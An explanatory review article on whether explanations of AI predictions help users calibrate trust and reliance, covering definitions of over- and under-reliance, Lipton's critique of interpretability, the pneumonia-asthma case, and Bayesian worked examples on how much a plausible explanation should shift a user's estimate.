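# Do explanations help users trust AI predictions and judge how often they are right?

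## What do trust, reliance and explanation mean when a computer makes a prediction?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to show people why an AI system gave a particular output. In this field, a prediction is any output that a system gives as its answer, such as a diagnosis, a house price, a label on a photograph or a reply to a question. It need not be about the future. An explanation is anything that appears with the prediction as a reason for it.

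Designers who add explanations to predictions usually hope that seeing a reason will make people more willing to accept a prediction and better able to judge how much to rely on the system. An explanation can increase acceptance but make that judgment worse, for instance if it leads people to accept every prediction. To tell these effects apart, researchers need separate terms for what people feel about a system, what they do with its predictions, and how well each matches the system's actual performance.

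### Kinds of explanation

When a prediction is based on a table of data, designers often explain it with feature weights, numbers that measure how far each input pushed the prediction one way or the other. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, gave people the records of Portuguese university students, each with a prediction that the student would graduate or drop out. The weights showed how grades, credits, tuition payments and other entries counted for or against that prediction. Some participants saw the weights as red and green highlights on the table, some as a bar chart and some as a paragraph of text, so an explanation can present the same content in different formats.

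For images, the nearest equivalent is a heat map, also called a saliency map, which uses a layer of colour to mark the parts of the picture that most influenced the output. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) put these maps beside close-up photographs of skin lesions, together with a score from 0 to 100 for the likelihood of melanoma.

A system can also show similar cases. An estimate of £300,000 for a house might come with the sale prices of three houses of the same size on nearby streets, and the user compares them with the estimate.

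Written explanations have become common with language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to generate more of it. In a fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), a language model labelled claims as true or false. One kind of explanation was a few short numbered paragraphs about the passages in two source documents that had most affected the verdict.

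A reasoning trace is step-by-step text that a language model generates before its answer. If a user asks whether a 15% discount brings a £40 coat under £35, the model might write "15% of 40 is 6, 40 minus 6 is 34, 34 is less than 35" and then answer "yes".

None of these formats guarantees that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the prediction. Readers can more easily tell whether it is plausible, meaning that it makes sense to them. In an extreme case, the first round of Spillner and colleagues' experiments used no working model. The researchers fixed every prediction in advance, so that 11 of 15 were right, and then worked backwards from each prediction to calculate how well each entry in the student's record fitted it. Participants saw sensible-looking weights that had played no part in producing the predictions. The researchers did this deliberately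 and used a real model in a later round, but any post-hoc explanation, one that software produces after the prediction, may also fail to describe how the prediction came about. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton contrasts such explanations with transparency, where people can follow the workings of the model itself.

A confidence score is the system's stated probability that a given prediction is right. Unlike an explanation, it gives no reason for the prediction. Many interfaces show both. Warren and colleagues displayed a certainty figure with every prediction, including those without a real explanation, to see what the written reasons added.

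### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on autopilots and factory controllers, which Lee and See (2004) reviewed in *Trust in Automation*. They define trust as the user's attitude that the machine will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is an action, which for predictions means accepting or following them. In Lee and See's model, beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to actions such as reliance if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it or engaging it takes more effort than it saves. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance once time pressure, risk and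 self-confidence play a part.

Over-reliance is accepting a wrong prediction, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. Lee and See describe similar failures with older machines. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

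Researchers usually measure trust with rating scales, on which users mark how far they agree with each of several statements, often from 1 to 7. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, built such a scale for a related attitude, the feeling that one can predict a system's behaviour, with items such as "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior." Some studies ask about the system as a whole and some about each prediction. Ventura and colleagues did both, and found that people had trouble distinguishing between their trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. A "trust" score may therefore reflect a good deal of perceived accuracy, the user's own estimate of how often the system is right.

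For reliance there are two simple counts, which He and colleagues (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, write as fractions:

- Agreement fraction = final decisions that match the system's prediction ÷ all decisions.
- Switch fraction = decisions that the user changed to match the prediction ÷ decisions where the user at first disagreed with it.

Measuring the switch fraction requires people to answer once alone and again after seeing the prediction. This order has become the norm. Raees and Papangelis (2026) found it in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. But Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions involve no independent first answer, and that people who have committed to one may cling to it.

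People who trust a system more tend to rely on it more, but the relationship is loose. Among the 208 people in Warren and colleagues' experiment, trust ratings correlated with following the system's predictions at 0.425, which leaves more than four fifths of the variation in one unexplained by the other. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot and then answer again. Ratings of the chatbot mostly tracked reliance on it, yet people followed one version on 61% of final trials while rating it 2.5 out of 7. In the interview study *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they trusted AI systems little but used them a lot, and trusted human experts but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. These self-reports are weaker evidence than recorded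 choices, but they also suggest that trust and use can differ. Higher trust ratings in an experiment therefore do not establish that people relied on the system more, or vice versa.

### How often the system is right, and whether it is right this time

A system's accuracy is the share of its predictions that are right, and a user's trust is calibrated when it matches that accuracy. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what the system can do and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. Calibration is easiest to check when users estimate accuracy as a percentage. A user who estimates 80% for a system that is right 80% of the time is calibrated, but a trust rating of 5 out of 7 has no clear equivalent in accuracy. Lee and See add that trust should also have resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce large differences in trust, and specificity, meaning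 that trust changes with the system's capability across functions and over time.

The user may also want to know whether a particular prediction is right. Discrimination is the ability to accept right predictions more often than wrong ones. In *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?*, Schemmer and colleagues (2022) use this idea to define appropriate reliance, which people show when they can tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly.

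A person can know how often a model is right without knowing which of its predictions to believe. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) imagine a model that is no more accurate overall than a coin toss, but whose errors follow a pattern. A credit-scoring model, for instance, might be right more often about some groups of applicants than others. An explanation that revealed this pattern would let a loan officer anticipate which scores to believe, even though the model's accuracy would still be 50%. They argue that trust in a model's correctness properly means having access to the patterns that distinguish its correct predictions from its incorrect ones.

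### A worked example

Suppose a system makes 100 predictions and 80 of them are right. Anna accepts 72 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones. Ben accepts 84% of each, as he would if he paid no attention to the content and accepted at random at that rate. (His fractions are averages over many such batches.)

| | 80 right predictions | 20 wrong predictions | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna accepts | 72 (90%) | 12 (60%) | 84 (84%) |
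| Anna rejects | 8 (10%) | 8 (40%) | 16 (16%) |
| Ben accepts | 67.2 (84%) | 16.8 (84%) | 84 (84%) |
| Ben rejects | 12.8 (16%) | 3.2 (16%) | 16 (16%) |

Anna accepts 72 of the 80 right predictions and 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so her overall acceptance rate is 84%. Her over-reliance, the share of wrong predictions she accepts, is 60%, and her under-reliance, the share of right predictions she rejects, is 10%. Her discrimination is the difference between her acceptance rates for right and wrong predictions, 90% minus 60%, or 30 percentage points. Ben also accepts 84% overall, but he accepts right and wrong predictions at the same rate, so his over-reliance is 84%, his under-reliance is 16% and his discrimination is zero. Although only Anna can tell right predictions from wrong ones, the two could give identical answers on a trust questionnaire, and both would be perfectly calibrated if they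 put the system's accuracy at 80%.

Published figures need care because definitions vary. Schoeffer and colleagues use "over-reliance" to mean accepting a larger share of predictions than the system gets right. By that definition, Anna and Ben over-rely equally, because both accept 84% of the predictions of a system that is right 80% of the time.

The accuracy of the final decisions can mislead too. If these are yes-or-no questions, rejecting a wrong prediction yields the right answer. Anna then ends with 72 + 8 = 80 right answers, exactly what she would get by accepting everything, because the eight errors she catches cost her eight good predictions. For a user like Ben, who accepts right and wrong predictions at the same rate *a*, Schoeffer and colleagues derive the expected final accuracy when the system's own accuracy is *p*:

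final accuracy = *a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *p*)

For Ben this is 0.84 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.20 = 0.704, or about 70%. Whenever the system does better than chance, final accuracy rises with *a* and reaches *p* when the user accepts every prediction. A user who cannot tell right predictions from wrong ones therefore does best by accepting them all, and cannot be more accurate than the system. So an explanation could raise Ben's final accuracy from 70% towards 80% just by making him accept more predictions, even if he got no better at telling which were right.

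Anna's gap doesn't show where her discrimination comes from. Suppose she had first answered each question alone, and had given the same answer as the system on 60 of its 80 right predictions and 8 of its 20 wrong ones. When she then sees the predictions, she keeps her answer wherever the two match, as people nearly always do (in Spillner and colleagues' data, they abandoned a matching answer in only 0.68% of cases). She switches to 12 of the 20 right predictions she had disagreed with, and to 4 of the 12 wrong ones. She again accepts 72 right predictions and 12 wrong ones, but 68 of those 84 are answers she already held.

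Schemmer and colleagues designed two measures to remove that overlap. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the user switched to the prediction after being wrong at first when the prediction was right, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the user kept their own answer when it was right and the prediction was wrong, here 8 of 12, or 67%. Together, the two measures use only 32 of the 100 cases. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of their 22 experiments measured relative AI reliance and 13 measured plain over-reliance, so results from different laboratories are often hard to compare.

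Before Anna had seen any predictions, her answers matched 75% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. This gap of 35 points came entirely from her knowledge of the subject. After she saw the predictions, the gap was 30 points. A gap in a group that saw explanations therefore means little without a comparison group that saw the same predictions and no explanations.

### Warranted trust

A user's trust can match a system's performance by accident. Jacovi and colleagues therefore separate trust from trustworthiness, which is the system's ability to meet a stated commitment, such as being accurate or treating racial groups equally. They call trust warranted when trustworthiness causes it. In their example, a user trusts a model because it has a polished interface. The model may well be good, since a generous budget tends to pay for both, but the user would still trust it if someone secretly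 made its predictions worse, so the trust is unwarranted. They propose testing for this by measuring trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

They also hold that trust requires risk, and that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task therefore measures nothing of interest. This objection applies to much of the experimental research. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, many of them paid online workers with little at stake in the answers.

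Warranted trust can come from a track record, such as a doctor's long history of correct diagnoses. Jacovi and colleagues call this extrinsic trust. Intrinsic trust comes from the reasoning itself, as when a doctor cites respected studies. Explanations might contribute to intrinsic trust, but the user has to understand how the model really reached its prediction, and that process has to match the user's prior idea of good reasoning. A lay person who doesn't know how a specialist should reach a diagnosis gains no intrinsic trust from even the simplest, most readable model.

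## What did Lipton say about explanations and trust?

A machine learning model is interpretable if people can understand it or the reasons for its predictions. By the mid-2010s, researchers often justified the interpretable models they proposed as a way to earn users' trust. Zachary Lipton examined this justification in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a 2016 workshop paper that he revised for the magazine *Communications of the ACM* in 2018. The paper grew out of *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, a 2015 post on the website KDnuggets in which he asked whether neural networks are really harder to interpret than simple statistical models.

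Lipton found that some authors called interpretability a prerequisite for trust, including Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in a 2016 paper on explaining the predictions of any classifier. Few authors defined interpretability precisely, and he thought the meaning of trust was just as unclear.

Lipton starts with how developers normally evaluate a model. They hold back some examples with known answers, run the model on them and count how many predictions are correct. This test requires only the predictions and the right answers. Lipton reasons that if people who have the score still want an interpretation, they must care about something the score doesn't measure.

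### Four meanings of trust

Lipton argues that if trust is simply confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model should be demonstrably trustworthy and "interpretability would serve no purpose". Suppose a spam filter correctly sorts 9,800 of 10,000 messages held back from training. Users can see how often it is right from its 98% accuracy, and highlighting the suspicious words in each message would add nothing to that figure.

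Trust might instead be a feeling. People may be more at ease with a model they understand, even if this has no practical use. An explanation could produce this feeling whether the model was right 60% or 98% of the time, and a trust questionnaire would show the same increase in trust in both cases.

Third, trust could mean confidence that a model will do well at what people want from it, in the conditions where they will use it. Lipton's example is a model that forecasts crime rates to help police decide where to send officers. People might trust its forecasts to be accurate but not trust it to account for racial bias in the crime records, or for its own effects, since sending more officers to a neighbourhood can lead to more arrests there. A high score on past records would not show that the model accounts for either problem.

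Finally, trusting a model might mean being comfortable handing over control to it. Lipton points out that people may then care about which cases the model gets right, as well as how many. If it makes mistakes only on the kinds of cases that people also get wrong, they lose nothing by letting it decide. But if it fails on cases that people would get right, there may always be an advantage in keeping a human supervisor.

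Suppose a doctor and a model diagnose the same 100 patients, and each gets 90 right. If both are wrong about the same ten patients, the hospital can leave the diagnoses to the model without adding errors. But the model's ten errors might all be on patients the doctor got right. The doctor and the model then disagree about 20 patients, and each is right about ten of them. A supervisor who knew which of them to believe could get all 100 right, while a doctor who overruled the model every time would still get only 90 right. The benefit of supervision therefore depends on how well the supervisor can tell the model's correct diagnoses from its errors. The model is 90% accurate in both situations, so the hospital can't tell from that figure alone which one it is in.

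### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Lipton divides methods for making models interpretable into transparency and post-hoc explanation. A model is transparent in the strictest sense if a person could work through its whole calculation from the inputs in a reasonable time. A weaker sense requires only that each part of the model be understandable on its own. Another requires only that researchers understand the training procedure, for instance by proving that it always reaches a single solution.

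Simple models are not automatically interpretable. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, but nobody can keep thousands of weights in mind. Individual weights can also mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. A reader who saw only a positive weight might conclude that vaccination causes flu.

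Post-hoc explanations can be useful without showing how the model works. Lipton compares them to the reasons people give for their own decisions, which may come from a different process than the decisions did. Post-hoc explanations let developers explain an opaque model without replacing it with a less accurate one.

Lipton describes a system whose explanations may not be faithful. One model chose actions in a game, and researchers trained a second model to describe the first one's strategy by reproducing explanations that human players had given. The second model's text could therefore be plausible without describing how the first model chose its actions. A heat map, another kind of explanation, applies only to the exact image it was computed for, and changing a single pixel may produce a very different map.

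Lipton mainly warns against explanations that developers optimise "to placate subjective demands". For example, a team might try several styles of explanation, ask users which they prefer and keep the favourite, without ever comparing the explanations with the model's workings or its errors. The team could end up with explanations that are plausible but misleading, without intending to deceive anyone. Lipton sees a precedent in hiring and university admissions, where institutions have attributed decisions to qualities such as "leadership" when the real cause was racial or gender discrimination.

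In the 2018 version, Lipton added that research on written explanations had "dodged the issue of correctness", sometimes by asking people what they liked, and that visual explanations had no rigorous standard of correctness either. Lipton warned in both versions that trust can be the wrong goal. A hospital might choose a transparent model to gain doctors' trust and give up accuracy that would have helped patients.

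Lipton recommends that anyone who proposes a post-hoc method state a clear objective and show evidence that the method achieves it. He does not claim that reading explanations teaches users how often a model is right, but his demand for evidence suggests a way to test that hypothesis. Researchers can check whether people who see explanations are better at estimating the system's accuracy, or at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones, than people who see only the predictions. Lipton did not run such experiments or predict their results.

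### When is measured accuracy not enough?

The argument that accuracy makes interpretability unnecessary works only if the test resembles the situations in which people will use the model. Lipton gives several examples where the two differ. If the only orange objects in a collection of photographs are basketballs, a model may learn to label anything orange as a basketball. Such a model would still score well on held-back photographs from the same collection, but it would label a pumpkin as a basketball.

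A model's test scores also go out of date. An online shop adds new products and its customers' tastes change, so an old test of its recommendation model may no longer apply. People can also change their behavior in response to a model. Borrowers can improve their credit scores by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which may make the scores a worse guide to who will repay.

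According to Shen's *Trust in AI* (2022), a common mistake with early medical models was to test a model on one hospital's patients and conclude that it would work at another. Doctors at the second hospital have no measured accuracy to rely on until someone collects cases with known outcomes there.

Lipton's medical example comes from Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks gave the best results, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. An AUC of 0.86 means that when a randomly chosen patient who died is compared with a randomly chosen patient who survived, the model gives the higher risk to the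 one who died 86% of the time.

The team also trained a system that produced readable rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. In the data, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home might have denied them that treatment.

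Ordinary testing would not have exposed the problem. The asthmatic patients in the test data had received the same intensive care, so a model that predicted a low risk for them was correct. Exposing the problem would have required testing the model on asthmatic patients whom doctors had sent home, and creating such a group would have been unethical. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern and decided not to use them. They knew ways to correct for asthma, but they could not tell what else might need correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received extra care that made them look safe to send home. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, because they could see the weight for asthma and change it by hand.

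Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate kind of transparent model on records of 14,199 patients from the same project. It adds up a separate risk score for each input and for a few pairs of inputs, and experts can inspect each score as a graph. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two similar ones that the original study had not recognised, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. In a later talk, Caruana (2022) argued that a model with such patterns works well for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to make treatment decisions. Insurers want to predict what will happen under the care that patients normally get, whereas doctors are deciding what care to give.

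This is good evidence that inspecting a model can uncover a fault that its test score does not reveal. It is much weaker evidence that explanations help ordinary users judge how far to trust a prediction. Researchers found the fault by examining a whole transparent model, and to recognize it they needed to know that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. They learned that the test score was unsuitable for deciding whom to send home, but not how accurate the model would be in that use.

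### Can people judge trustworthiness from behaviour alone?

Shen argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and that being able to run the model at will is both. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and people with new pacemakers check their pulse by hand at first but gradually stop worrying. Like Jacovi and colleagues, Shen ties trust to a stated commitment. A full statement specifies the task, the kind of cases and what counts as success. Trustworthiness is then a probability:

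P(the model meets the commitment | the evidence about its behaviour)

The vertical bar means "given". Anyone who can run the model on whatever cases they like can gather this evidence without seeing inside it. Shen argues against relying on inspection alone because it works for very simple programs but becomes unreliable as they grow more complicated. Programmers test code even after reading it carefully, and regulators require drug trials even when the theory behind a drug is convincing. Shen accepts that understanding how a simple model works can be enough for a simple commitment, so the claim that running the model is necessary applies to many real problems, but not all.

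The claim that running the model is sufficient follows almost directly from the definition, but it assumes that the right test cases exist. In the pneumonia study, the researchers could have given a neural network two patient records that differed only in asthma and seen that it predicted a lower risk for the patient with asthma. That would have revealed the suspicious pattern without examining the model's internals. But someone would have had to think of testing asthma first, whereas the readable rules showed them the pattern. Even then, running the model would have produced only more predictions, and the researchers would still not have known how many untreated asthmatics would die.

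Shen allows for much of this. Inspection can require little or no new data, and it can help when people have not yet worked out exactly what they want from a model. It is especially useful for finding faults. If an image model relies on spoons to identify chocolate sauce, we can predict that it will fail on pictures of sauce without a spoon. Finding that a model uses sensible features is much weaker evidence that it will succeed. On this view, explanations can more easily give people good reason to lower their trust than to raise it. Post-hoc explanations add a difficulty because users must also decide whether to trust the explanation.

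Most users cannot test a model as thoroughly as its developers can. A patient who receives one diagnosis, for example, cannot run the model on thousands of cases with known answers. Shen therefore wants developers to test the model and give users clear evidence about how it behaves, including its weaknesses.

### Is it a mistake to expect explanations to calibrate trust?

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) attack explainable AI more strongly in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper by nearly fifty researchers. They list five false assumptions behind explainable AI, the last being that explanations can calibrate users' trust. They cite an experiment in which people took the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence instead of judging its content. When the system was wrong, participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The criticism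 covers only post-hoc explanations of complex models, so it does not apply to the transparent models in the pneumonia case.

They also make a logical argument about the many post-hoc methods that explain a complex model by building a simpler one to imitate it. If the simpler model captured the original completely and faithfully, people could understand the original and would not need the imitation. If it did not, they would need another explanation of how the two models differ, then an explanation of that explanation, and so on without end.

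The argument's standard for explanations is too high. An incomplete account of a model can still help a user if it looks different when the prediction is wrong. A heat map that highlighted the hospital's logo on an X-ray instead of the lung would give a doctor a reason to doubt the prediction, even if the map left out most of the model's calculation. Experiments are needed to show whether real explanations do this often enough to be useful.

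Afroogh and colleagues want experts to verify and certify AI systems, much as doctors relied on clinical trials to prescribe paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works. They also allow that design might help calibrate trust. They suggest interfaces that make users stop and consider why a recommendation might be wrong, and they acknowledge that an explanation that lowers trust by exposing a system's limits could count as a success. The experiments they cite support a narrower conclusion than their heading, namely that adding an explanation does not reliably calibrate trust and can increase over-reliance.

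## How could an explanation carry information about how often a system is right?

Suppose a user sees 20 predictions, each with an explanation, and never learns which predictions were right. The explanations could still change the user's estimate of the system's accuracy. The user might use them to check the answers, might notice that the system based a prediction on something irrelevant, or might think the system is competent because it gives reasons or words them well. The first two can expose errors, but giving well-worded reasons is not evidence of accuracy by itself, because a system that explains every prediction also explains its wrong ones, often just as fluently.

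### Checking the answer, spotting a bad basis, assuming competence

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, give an example of an explanation that lets the reader check the answer. They gave InstructGPT, an early language model from OpenAI, some paragraphs and asked how many chapters the manga artist Yōko Shōji's most famous series has. The model answered 64, explaining that the series is "Seito Shokun!" and has 64 chapters. But the text gives 24 for that series, and 64 for a different title. A reader can find the mistake by comparing the explanation with the text, without knowing how the model works. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only when they make this kind of check possible.

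Sometimes the user can't check the answer but can see that the system had a poor reason for it. In *Shared Interest*, Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021) compared heat maps with the objects people had outlined in photographs. They describe a classifier that wrongly labelled a picture "arctic fox" because of the snow in the background. A user who knows little about foxes can still see that snow is a bad reason for naming an animal. If snow turns up in many of the explanations, the user can expect errors on other animals in winter scenes.

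Explanations can also change how predictable a system seems without helping people predict what it will do. In an experiment with 200 people, Schuff and colleagues found this effect when they added explanations to the output of a program that classified texts by sentiment.

### How much should a plausible explanation change the user's mind?

A plausible explanation is evidence that a prediction is right only if plausible explanations are more common with right predictions than with wrong ones. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, shows how much the explanation should change our estimate that the prediction is right. It combines how likely the prediction was to be right beforehand with how often right predictions and wrong predictions come with plausible explanations.

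Take a system that is right 80% of the time. Suppose that a user finds the explanation plausible for 90% of its right predictions and 60% of its wrong ones. (These rates are invented for illustration.) Out of 100 predictions, the user would on average see:

| | Right predictions | Wrong predictions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible explanation | 72 | 12 | 84 |
| Implausible explanation | 8 | 8 | 16 |

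Of the 84 predictions with a plausible explanation, 72 are right, or about 86%. Of the 16 with an implausible explanation, 8 are right, or 50%. Anna would get the same results as in the earlier example if she accepted every prediction with a plausible explanation and rejected the others.

Bayes' rule is the same calculation written with probabilities:

P(right | plausible) = P(plausible | right) × P(right) ÷ P(plausible) = 0.90 × 0.80 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 0.86

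Before the user reads the explanation, the odds that a prediction is right are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. Plausible explanations accompany 90% of right predictions and 60% of wrong ones, so seeing one multiplies the odds by 1.5, making them 6 to 1, or 86%. Implausible explanations accompany 10% of right predictions and 40% of wrong ones, so seeing one divides the odds by 4, making them 1 to 1, or 50%. In this example, an implausible explanation is much stronger evidence than a plausible one, which fits Shen's view that inspection is better at finding faults than at establishing that a model works. If plausible explanations were equally common with right and wrong predictions, seeing one should not change the user's estimate.

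How much people can learn from an explanation depends partly on how carefully they read it. Ye and Durrett tested InstructGPT on 250 questions about passages that included misleading paragraphs, and it answered 62% of them correctly. They then judged whether each explanation's statements matched the passages and whether the answer followed from the explanation. Their percentages imply that the statements matched for about 98% of right answers and 49% of wrong ones, while the answer followed from the explanation for about 98% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. A reader who found that the statements matched could therefore raise their estimate of the chance that the answer was right from 62% to 76%, while a reader who checked only that the answer followed from the explanation could raise it to 67%.

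On another task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the answer followed from nearly 99% of the explanations, but only 62% of the answers were right. So at least 97% of the wrong answers came with an explanation that supported them. InstructGPT was far weaker than current models, but more recent results also show that a satisfying explanation can be weak evidence that an answer is right.

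Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high-school graduates a language model's answers to science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and most of the problems were too hard for the participants to solve themselves. Participants rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The published figures imply that they found post-hoc explanations helpful for about 84% of right answers and 82% of wrong ones. An answer with a helpful explanation therefore had about a 51% chance of being right, compared with 50% for all answers. For reasoning traces, the rates were about 62% and 51%, which would make that chance 55%. Each rate comes from only about 100 ratings, so even the 11-point gap for reasoning traces could be due to chance.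 Helpfulness is also not quite the same as plausibility.

An explanation may contain more information than readers get out of it. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, had the language model DeepSeek-R1 classify film reviews, news stories and short descriptions of things such as albums and companies. A simple statistical model, trained on the same tasks, identified the words in each text that counted for or against a label. When DeepSeek-R1 was right, its explanations mentioned more of the supporting words and fewer of the contradicting ones than when it was wrong. But to use this pattern, a reader needs an independent idea of which words matter, which Patil got from the statistical model.

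### Can plausible explanations reveal a system's overall accuracy?

A user who knows how often plausible explanations accompany right and wrong predictions can work backwards to the system's accuracy. Let *h* be the share of right predictions with a plausible explanation, *f* the share of wrong predictions with one, and *s* the share of all predictions with one. Since every prediction is either right or wrong,

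*s* = *h* × accuracy + *f* × (1 − accuracy)

Rearranging this gives

accuracy = (*s* − *f*) ÷ (*h* − *f*)

In the example, *s* is 84%, so the accuracy is (0.84 − 0.60) ÷ (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.24 ÷ 0.30 = 80%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is when their test misses some cases and gives some false positives.

The answer is exact only if the user knows *s* exactly, and a user who has seen 20 predictions can only estimate it roughly. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate from a sample and the true value. For a share *s* in *n* cases it is √(*s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *n*), which here is √(0.84 × 0.16 ÷ 20), or about 8 percentage points. The formula for accuracy divides by *h* − *f*, or 0.30, which increases the error to about 27 points.

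If the user could instead count how many of the 20 predictions were right, the standard error would be √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 20), or 9 percentage points. To get the same precision from explanations, the user would have to read about 187 of them. A user who read only 20 explanations could easily estimate that an 80% accurate system is right 55% of the time.

This gets worse as the gap between *h* and *f* shrinks. Suppose a system writes fluent text whatever it predicts, and users find the explanation plausible for 95% of right predictions and 92% of wrong ones. If the system is right 80% of the time, 94.4% of its explanations will seem plausible. If it is right only half the time, 93.5% will. Twenty cases are too few to detect that difference. A user who found 19 of 20 explanations plausible would calculate an accuracy of 100%, and one who found 18 plausible would get minus 67%, which is meaningless.

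Users also rarely know *h* and *f*. They could estimate both by noting which explanations seemed plausible for predictions with known outcomes, but with those outcomes they could simply count the right predictions. A developer could measure and publish the two rates, but they may differ in other settings. On an artificial puzzle task, Ye and Durrett's figures imply that InstructGPT's explanations matched the facts for about 8% of wrong answers when the explanation came after the answer, and for about 58% when it came first.

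Guessing the rates introduces an error that more cases can't remove. If the user in the first example thought that only 40% of wrong predictions had plausible explanations, when the real figure was 60%, the formula would give an accuracy of 88% even after thousands of predictions. Few users would do this arithmetic. A user who took the share of plausible explanations as the system's accuracy would estimate 84% in the first example, which is nearly right. With the uniformly fluent system, the same user would estimate about 94% whether the system was right 80% of the time or half the time.

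### Why can a faithful explanation look wrong?

These calculations don't require explanations to be faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights don't reflect how the program reached its answer, but they would still help users, who would accept the answers with sensible-looking highlights and doubt the others. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that better decisions by users show only that plausibility is correlated with correctness, and are not evidence of faithfulness.

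Faithfulness matters when the user reasons about what the system relied on. Suppose a heat map highlights a hospital's logo on an X-ray, and a doctor concludes that the model will fail on X-rays from other hospitals. The conclusion makes sense if the model used the logo. If the map is unfaithful, the doctor may reject good predictions because of a fault the model doesn't have. An unfaithful map could also highlight the lung when the model used the logo, and the doctor would have no reason to be suspicious.

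Users can't solve this problem by preferring explanations that look right, because models often use information that people would not. In one of Boggust and colleagues' examples, a classifier correctly identified an electric locomotive, but the heat map highlighted the tracks around it. Tracks are a good clue in most photographs of trains, so this odd-looking explanation may well be faithful. In another example, the classifier called a snowplough a pickup truck, although the highlighted area closely matched the vehicle that people had outlined. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a language model's explanation can also faithfully describe the reasoning behind a wrong prediction.

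In the pneumonia study, the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death faithfully described what the system had learned, and it was useful because doctors found it implausible. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that researchers should not try to avoid implausible explanations, since these are the really useful ones. If a team revised its explanations until users found all of them plausible, both *h* and *f* would rise to 100%, and the explanations would no longer help anyone recognise an error.

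### How faithful are post-hoc explanations?

Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need one. Researchers therefore test explanations against the model's behaviour. A common test deletes the inputs that the explanation marks as important, to see whether the prediction changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that such tests suit language models, which may react to trivial changes such as a missing comma, or go on predicting a text's sentiment after someone has removed every word that expresses it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. (Reasoning traces raise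 further questions of their own.)

Some explanations clearly fail to describe the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that replaces a trained model's learned numbers with random ones. This destroys whatever the model had learned, so a heat map that describes the model should change. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, the maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the learned numbers. A user could learn about the pictures from such maps, but not about the model.

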